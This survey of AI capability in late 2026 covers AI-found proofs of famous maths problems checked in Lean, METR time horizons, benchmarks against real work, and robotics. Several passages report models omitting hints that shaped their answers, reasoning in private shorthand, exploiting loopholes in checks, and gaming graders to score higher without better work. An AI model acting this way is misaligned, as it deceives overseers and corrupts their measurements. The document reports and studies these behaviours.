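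Kempt and Lavie therefore want to retire the phrase "stochastic parrot", which the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for models that string words together without understanding them. They argue that a parrot, unlike a language model, does not get information from its own utterances. They still think that the models lack understanding and common sense, which makes their reasoning brittle, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it. Someone who holds that reasoning requires understanding will reject their definition of reasoning but can accept the same test results, as with the Chinese room.

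The steps a language model writes out before answering can leave out something that affected its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

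Kempt and Lavie cite a study by Jacob Pfau and colleagues (2024) in which models did as well on some tasks with meaningless filler tokens as with a written chain of thought, but failed when they had neither. Filler gives a network more positions to calculate with, so the network can do more work in parallel. But identical filler tokens cannot carry the result of one pass to the next, so they should not help with a long series of swaps.

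Circuit theory therefore suggests when the written steps contribute to the answer. If a question needs no more rounds of work than the model has layers, the model can work out the answer internally, and the text may be an explanation made up afterwards. If it needs many more rounds, and the model has no other way to repeat its layers, the intermediate results have to pass through the text. Even then, people may not be able to read them. Kempt and Lavie mention early signs that reasoning models develop their own shorthand, using words with meanings they don't have in any human language.

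## Open mathematical problems solved by AI

Original mathematics was long a standard example of what machines could not do, and Penrose based his case on mathematical insight. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with very different amounts of human help. If a model's answer is a formal proof, a computer program can check every step, so people can find out whether the answer is right even when they cannot follow the model's written reasoning.

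### Many attempts and a strict checker

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of proving a theorem each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 99.3% chance that at least one of 5,000 will be correct. A checking program can then pick out the correct proof from thousands of wrong ones, many of them plausible, so that a mathematician doesn't have to. This works even if only one attempt is correct, whereas voting between attempts, which helped models with the Tower of Hanoi, fails when most attempts make the same mistake. A checker can also reject a bad step during an attempt, before the model builds on it.

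Lean is the proof checker used for most of the results below. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code is correct, and mathematicians later adopted it. In December 2020, the German mathematician Peter Scholze publicly backed an effort to check what he thought might be his most important theorem, adding "Better be sure it's correct". Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Lean had confirmed his proof by July 2021.

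To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, you first define "even", for example as "twice some whole number". If the two numbers are 2m and 2n, their sum is 2(m + n), which fits the definition. Lean breaks this argument into elementary steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks each one. But the kernel does not check whether the definition is the one you meant. If you mistakenly defined "even" as "greater than zero", Lean would accept a proof that the sum of two "even" numbers is "even", but the proof would only show that the sum of two positive numbers is positive.

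Earlier results were more modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve tried 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 and equalled it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May 2026 George Tsoukalas and colleagues described an agent that proposes proofs and has Lean check each step. It solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

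### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids cannot do this, so such a "blowup" would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A proof that the motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts would win the prize, and so would finding a blowup under a smooth outside force.

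OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an unreleased model found such a blowup. On 1 September the company set AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Staff gave different groups different versions of each problem, so for Navier–Stokes some groups looked for a proof of smoothness and others for a blowup.

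One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that smooths a fluid's motion. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup that needs no outside force on the fluid. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and check it. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens, and OpenAI executives put its cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

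In the solution, a vortex spirals inward and grows longer and thinner, moving ever faster while its energy stays finite. The hard part was making the terms of the equations grow without limit yet cancel precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth. People chose the problem, identified the promising line of work and passed ideas between groups, but according to OpenAI, the agents came up with those ideas.

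The origin of the approach is disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year developing a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Alpöge works at Anthropic, and the pair used its language models. On 15 August they proved a blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI tackled Navier–Stokes after learning of the pair's work.

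OpenAI replies that it had heard only a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was published. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents still had to use the method to prove the Navier–Stokes result, and nobody else is known to have had a proof at the time.

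Buckmaster and Alpöge went further on 20 November, with a heavily AI-assisted proof that a blowup can happen with no outside force. Terence Tao describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). The proof also has a computer-checkable version.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A smooth formula estimates how many prime numbers there are below any given number. For a million, the estimate is about 78,628, and the actual count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of that given number, which is 1,000 for a million. The hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the zeta function, which encodes the primes, equals zero lie on a single line.

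In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of these points proved to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Even a share of 100% could leave rare exceptions, so this was not a partial proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude, which also covers a generalised version for a family of related functions.

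Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together for months. Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem, then steered the search towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion for a late part of the proof (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). He published about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

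Nobody could have refereed that by reading it, but within a day volunteers had checked it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof passed four tests:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
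3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge proved with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a bug in Lean. Several separately written checkers accepted it, working from an exported copy that any malicious code in the original could not reach.

The last two tests guard against cheating as well as honest mistakes. On Lean Zulip (2025), the Lean community's chat forum, Violeta Hernández recalled that members immediately found many ways to cheat a proposed scheme for certifying Lean proofs. Cheating is a reasonable worry with AI systems, which have exploited loopholes in other tasks. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. That guarantee assumes set theory, so, as with Gentzen's proof about arithmetic, one has to trust something outside the system.

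Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version also passed every check. Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has drafted a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but as of 22 November the guide still relied on 13 intermediate claims that it did not prove.

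On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a conventional proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Experts who understand the argument are needed to determine whether such problems are real and whether Masullo can repair them.

### Half of the Yang–Mills problem

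Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that its mathematics makes sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The Millennium problem is to prove that it does, and that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, checked in Lean, of the existence half of the Yang-Mills existence and mass gap problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues write for the committee that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

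### A conjectured limit that turned out to be false

In October AI overturned two widely held beliefs about computation. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places, and the standard method takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps. After failing for decades to lower either exponent, computer scientists hypothesized that neither could be lowered, and used this to argue that many other problems had no faster methods either.

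Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, which refutes both hypotheses. Researchers already knew how to turn both problems into a question about multiplying tables of numbers. One table is tall and thin, with N rows and D columns, and the other is short and wide, with D rows and N columns. Their product has N<sup>2</sup> entries, but the question requires only about N<sup>2</sup>/√D of them. There were two obvious ways to get these:

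- Working out each wanted entry separately takes about N<sup>2</sup>√D steps.
- A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 works out the whole table in little more than N<sup>2</sup> steps, but most of the entries are not needed.

The new algorithm modifies Coppersmith's method, which splits the product into smaller and smaller products, like the branches of a tree. It skips every branch that leads only to unwanted entries. Because many wanted entries share most of their branches, this reduces the work to about N<sup>2</sup>/D<sup>0.063</sup> steps, fewer than one per entry in the full table. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches using other starting formulas, without success.

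An internal research version of Claude found the algorithm after an Anthropic employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. Instead, it found a way to solve that problem faster, first for average cases and then for all cases. The session used 16 million tokens, and nobody intervened. This is the clearest case in this section of a machine having the central idea on its own. A person had pointed Claude at the general area, and the ingredients were decades old, but nobody had suggested the idea.

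Anthropic then gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified, strengthened and extended it. Claude checked the main results in Lean once their paper was complete. Karingula and Lovett soon published a simpler argument with weaker exponents, which they also developed with AI agents, in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026).

The new algorithm has no practical use yet. For a million numbers, n<sup>1.9992</sup> is only about 1% less than n<sup>2</sup>, and the saving would not reach 50% until n was about 10<sup>376</sup>. These figures also exclude the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead. But even this small improvement disproves the hypotheses, which ruled out any reduction in the exponents. Many related problems, including one that arises when biologists compare the structures of RNA molecules, now have slightly faster methods too.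 For others, such as deciding whether any three of n points lie on a line, the main evidence that they are hard no longer holds, though nobody has found a faster method.

These results do not affect the question of whether P equals NP. Both problems were already in P, since n<sup>2</sup> and n<sup>3</sup> are fixed powers of n, and lowering those powers does not help with problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Arguments from worst-case hardness can therefore keep their main assumption, that P ≠ NP. But this is also a conjecture, supported partly by people's failure to find fast algorithms, and the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis shows that a faster algorithm can exist even when people have failed to find one. The undecidability of the halting problem is a theorem, so no algorithm can overturn it.

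### Successes and failures

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on 6 October give some idea of how often AI systems fail at open problems, which famous successes do not show. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), an unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on more than 370 of them, or about 9%, which is a remarkable rate for open problems.

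OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. Only about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so people have to check the rest for mistakes.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder's LessWrong post from early December 2026, gives a broader count. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Frequent mentions are an imperfect measure of importance, but no plausible change to the ranking would explain a jump this large.

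Djbinder found no support for the idea that computers are mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching through many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the existence of Yang–Mills theory are not counterexamples either.

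Tests with known answers show the same rapid change. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics questions. When Epoch launched the level in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last question no AI had answered, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the level saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

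### Consequences for the arguments about limits

The prediction that machines could not produce original mathematics has proved false. Human guidance cannot explain every such result, because nobody guided Claude to the 3SUM algorithm. That result is also hard to reconcile with Mappouras and Rossides's claim that algorithms cannot be truly creative, unless they count it as a mere recombination of Coppersmith's ideas.

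Gödel's incompleteness theorem still applies to Lean's logic, so if that logic is consistent, some truths of arithmetic can't be proved in it. The Riemann hypothesis is not one of them, since Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The proof also does not refute claims about understanding. Searle could say that Claude manipulated symbols until a checker accepted them, and Lean's acceptance of the proof would not contradict him. People were in a similar position for a while, since they knew from a complete proof that the Riemann hypothesis was true but could not yet explain why.

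The results also provide little evidence about how AI would perform in negotiations and other open social settings, where no program can reject a bad attempt and no one can repeat the same conversation 5,000 times.

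## Which abilities are advancing fastest, and why

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so AI's success in mathematics is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. The best-known attempt at a more general measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a stated success rate. On software tasks, the best models' horizon has grown from seconds in 2019 to about a working week in late 2026. On the work that AI companies give their own agents, it is more like a few hours.

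### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task, because √(1 × 4) = 2.
2. An AI agent with suitable tools attempts every task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating.
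3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)<sup>k</sup>)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. It depends on the logarithm of t, so going from one minute to two makes as much difference as going from one hour to two.

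In August 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points make k about 0.81. The curve gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Taken literally, it implies a 99% horizon of about half a minute. But METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require a great many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

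A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task.

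### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days, or grew about 3.6-fold a year. Measured from 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and measured from 2024, every 89 days, which would be about 17-fold a year.

The latest figures are much less certain than the early ones, because the tests contain few long tasks. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five, and estimated the others. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 14.5 hours with a 50% success rate, but only about one hour with an 80% success rate. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations on 3 March. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra,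 2026) gave the 50% figure as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cotra, who works at METR, is more impressed by the individual results than by the 12-hour figure, which she does not take literally. The tests had 19 software tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. By then METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the tests as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

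METR therefore needed harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier figures fairly well. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which three doublings would raise to about 43 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026.

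Most of the human times for the new tasks are again estimates, which affects the horizons more than the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in these times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, an untested bias that could also affect the doubling time.

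Doublings may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, so some of the growth since 2023 came from this easier range. The best models were well past that range in 2026, so it cannot explain that year's growth.

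### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's original tasks are mostly about software and unusually tidy. Each is self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score it. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. According to a METR note linked in its *Progress Report*, software maintainers would not accept many of the code changes that pass a benchmark's tests.

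OpenAI has published figures on the research tasks that its own staff give to agents. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, came out in November, and its estimates are more sobering. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

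| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 50% horizon on this work was probably between two and three hours in October, when it was about a week on METR's tests. But agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so the horizon on real work must have more than doubled in seven months.

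In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to compare 80% horizons on real work with the ones METR's tests would suggest. METR's tests suggest horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. According to Faisal, the horizons on real work are only about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

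The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and estimated them from an index of other benchmarks. Employees may also assign tasks that turn out to be impossible, an objection he discusses. But the direction of the gap is hard to dispute, since OpenAI reports it too. Agents have become much better at completing long tasks some of the time, but their reliability has improved more slowly.

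Other tests of real work show similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. AI is improving at this kind of work too, though METR has too few such tasks to measure how fast.

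### Freelance projects and exam questions

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether AI can do paid work from start to finish, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard in 2.5% of projects. Other agents made some basic errors, such as producing files that would not open and videos that stopped far too early.

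By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. A client would still reject most of Fable's work, but a jump of this size in 13 months on finished products judged by people is strong evidence that progress is not limited to problems with known answers.

The questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* come from experts in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other subjects, and each has a short, definite answer in an answer key. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues published the exam in early 2025. Fable 5.2 has since scored 74.2%.

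Two things exaggerate that rise. Phan and colleagues excluded questions that the models of the time could answer, so early scores were bound to be low. Fable also had tools, which the first models did not. Even so, few people could answer more than a handful of these questions outside their own subject. The exam tests expert knowledge and the ability to reason with it, but not whether a model can decide which question to ask or keep a project on course for a month.

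### Cars and robots

Waymo, the self-driving car company, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week in American cities. Its cars have driven over 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). That distance is long enough for a firm conclusion about injuries but not about deaths, because Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and so only about three deaths would be expected with human drivers.

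Waymo's driverless cars have done worse on freeways. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A human driver who had never seen such a closure would probably still have understood what the patrol cars were for. Waymo's system has an excellent average record but failed in a rare situation, which is the danger critics of machine learning describe when they write about distribution shift.

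Robots that handle objects are less advanced. The American company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* (2025) that a wheeled robot with two arms could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It put dishes in the sink and clothes in a basket, in jobs that took up to about 15 minutes, but it made mistakes and was much slower than a person.

Factory work is easier to set up for a robot than housework because the parts and surroundings stay the same. In *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025), the robot maker Figure describes a humanoid that loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours. This result showed that such a machine can work for months at a real plant, though only at one repetitive task. It is still far from a robot that could cook dinner in an unfamiliar house.

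### Automatic checking

Coding and mathematics have advanced fastest, and in both a program can often tell whether an answer is right. Developers exploit this through reinforcement learning, which here works as follows:

1. The model attempts the same problem many times.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the code.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights so that whatever it did in the successful attempts becomes more likely.
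4. The process repeats over a large number of problems.

With reinforcement learning, nobody has to write out a good solution, and scoring the model's attempts takes almost no work. But the method needs some successes to start from. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, then 100 attempts have only about a 1% chance of producing a success, so there is usually nothing to learn from. The method also needs quick results. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and by then it is hard to tell which decision was responsible for the outcome.

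METR's tests fit this account. The models do best on tasks where a program can check the result and worst on tasks that require a lot of judgement.

Some of that pattern could come from how researchers measure progress. Naam points out that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks because a machine can score them. Rapid progress at messy work would be harder to see, and developers tend to work on whatever the benchmarks measure.

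There are exceptions in both directions. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of the tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involve writing code to run and serve finished models. Such code has measurable goals, including speed, so measurable goals alone don't ensure fast progress. AI has improved at the freelance projects even though a person has to judge them. Parts of a project are checkable, such as whether a file opens. Developers can also train one model to grade another's work, though the graded model may then learn to score higher without doing the job any better.

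### The supply of data

Language models have far more material to learn from in some fields than in others. Programmers have put enormous amounts of code online, along with tests, bug reports and discussions of what went wrong. In most other jobs, people keep the finished product and throw away the record of how they made it. A published building plan does not include the sketches the architect rejected or the phone call that changed the client's mind.

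Robots have far less data to learn from. Physical Intelligence trained its household robot on only about 400 hours of recordings of similar robots working in homes. Most of its training examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and labelled pictures from the web. The experiments also give unusually direct evidence that variety matters. The robot did better in new homes as the company added recordings from more homes. With recordings from about 100 homes, it did nearly as well as a robot that had trained in the test home.

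The best evidence for language models comes from the tests with rare programming languages. Models did badly when they had few public examples to learn from, but agents that could run their programs overcame much of this disadvantage. Automatic checking can make up for missing data because every successful attempt provides a new example to learn from. Developers have a harder job where data and checking are both scarce, as in robotics or negotiation.

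### Errors over long tasks

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37%.

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 0.004%. An agent that looks almost perfect in a short demonstration can therefore be useless for a long job.

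The same arithmetic helps explain why horizons have grown so fast. With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of success falls to 50% after 69 steps; with a 0.1% error rate, that takes 693 steps. Cutting errors to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long, although the improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would hardly show in a short test. If developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, the horizon will keep doubling at the same pace.

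METR's figures allow a rough check of this explanation. If errors occur at a constant rate, the 50% horizon should be about three times as long as the 80% horizon, because ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1. It was 5.5 times as long for GPT-5 and, on METR's original estimate, about 14 times as long for Opus 4.6. The models failed at more short tasks and succeeded at more long ones than they would with a constant error rate. This is consistent with the finding that GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others. Compounding errors explain part of the pattern, but some tasks are hard for a model at any length because they contain a step it cannot do.

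An agent can also notice mistakes and correct them. If it corrects nine out of ten, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Voting on every move corrected errors in this way in the million-move Tower of Hanoi. Programmers' tests help coding agents find their mistakes, and the agents can also restore an earlier version of a file. A tactless message to a client can't be taken back, and the sender may not find out for weeks that it was a mistake.

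### Learning on the job

A new employee who needs four hours for a task may need only one by the tenth time. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. It can use anything in the current text, such as earlier messages and the results of its own work, but the next session starts from the same weights, so the task is as hard the tenth time as it was the first.

Researchers call the problem of getting models to keep learning *continual learning*. The obvious solution, continuing to train the model on its daily experience, can damage old skills because the same weights store everything the network has learned. This effect is known as catastrophic forgetting. Checking a changed model for new faults is also slow and expensive.

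Most agents instead keep written notes and read them at the start of each session. This works well for facts, such as a client's deadlines or the layout of a program, but it should work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. A violin student who forgot every lesson and had only notes to go by would improve slowly.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR's original time-horizon study, found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as a piece of software's maintainers to deal with the same issues. METR's human times come from people without experience on the project, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon matches a day's work by a new hire rather than by an experienced colleague.

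This may account for some of the gap between benchmarks and real work, where tasks depend on earlier conversations and on knowing how a company does things. The evidence is indirect, though. Hong's models may have fallen short of Epoch's standard for lack of context, lack of judgement or some other reason, and a fair test would have to give models and new employees the same weeks of experience.

### Moravec's paradox

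The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could play draughts and pass intelligence tests at an adult level, yet could not see and move about as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that they do it without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are not very good at it and find it difficult, even when the same task is easy for a computer.

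The contrast is sharper than when Moravec described it. AI systems now find proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, while the household robots of 2025 were slow at tidying a bedroom. His explanation shows only that physical skill takes more work than it appears to, not that it is beyond machines.

Much of the difficulty in robotics comes from causes that also slow AI elsewhere. A software agent can try 10,000 copies of a problem overnight, while a robot has to practise in real time, and someone has to put the dishes back and replace any broken glasses after each attempt. Simulators help, but they reproduce walking better than wet cloth. The robot also has to respond within a fraction of a second, so it cannot write a long chain of thought whenever something slips.

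Of the physical skills, machines have done best at driving, which avoids several of these problems. A car has few controls and has to avoid touching things, whereas a hand has to touch them with the right force. Human drivers can supply data on every trip, and roads have markings and rules. Even so, Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, took many years to reach its present record.

Robots can also improve with practice. In *π\*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence describes robots that learned from their own attempts and from human corrections as they folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On the hardest of these tasks, practice more than doubled the number of jobs they finished per hour and roughly halved their failure rate. The robots first learned skills by imitating people, then improved by trial and error, much as coding models do.

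### Abilities reached so far

In this table, "reached" means AI does at least as well as competent people on most tasks tested. "Partly reached" means it does so on a substantial share of them, or only under favourable conditions.

| Ability | Status in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answering expert questions that have short, definite answers | Reached | 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 8% in early 2025 |
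| Proving new theorems | Reached | AI-assisted proofs of several famous problems, with computer checks |
| Well-specified software tasks of up to about an hour | Reached | Opus 4.6 succeeded at about 80% in February, by METR's estimate |
| Driving on mapped city streets | Reached | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, by Waymo's calculation |
| Well-specified software tasks of about a week | Partly reached | GPT-6 Astra's horizon, as Faisal reports; most human times are estimates |
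| Research tasks of a few hours inside an AI company | Partly reached | 46% success at two to four hours and 35% at four to eight, according to EconoTimes |
| Complete freelance projects | Partly reached | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, up from 2.5% in October 2025 |
| Freeway driving | Partly reached | Waymo offered driverless rides but suspended them in November |
| Handling objects in homes and factories | Partly reached | Short tidying jobs and one repetitive factory task in 2025 |
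| Retaining what was learned on the job | Partly reached | Agents can reuse written notes, but their weights normally stay fixed |
| Varied office work to an employer's standard | Not reached | None of the six models that Hong tested met Epoch's standard |
| Designing evaluations that researchers would use | Not reached | METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, as Newsroom America reports |
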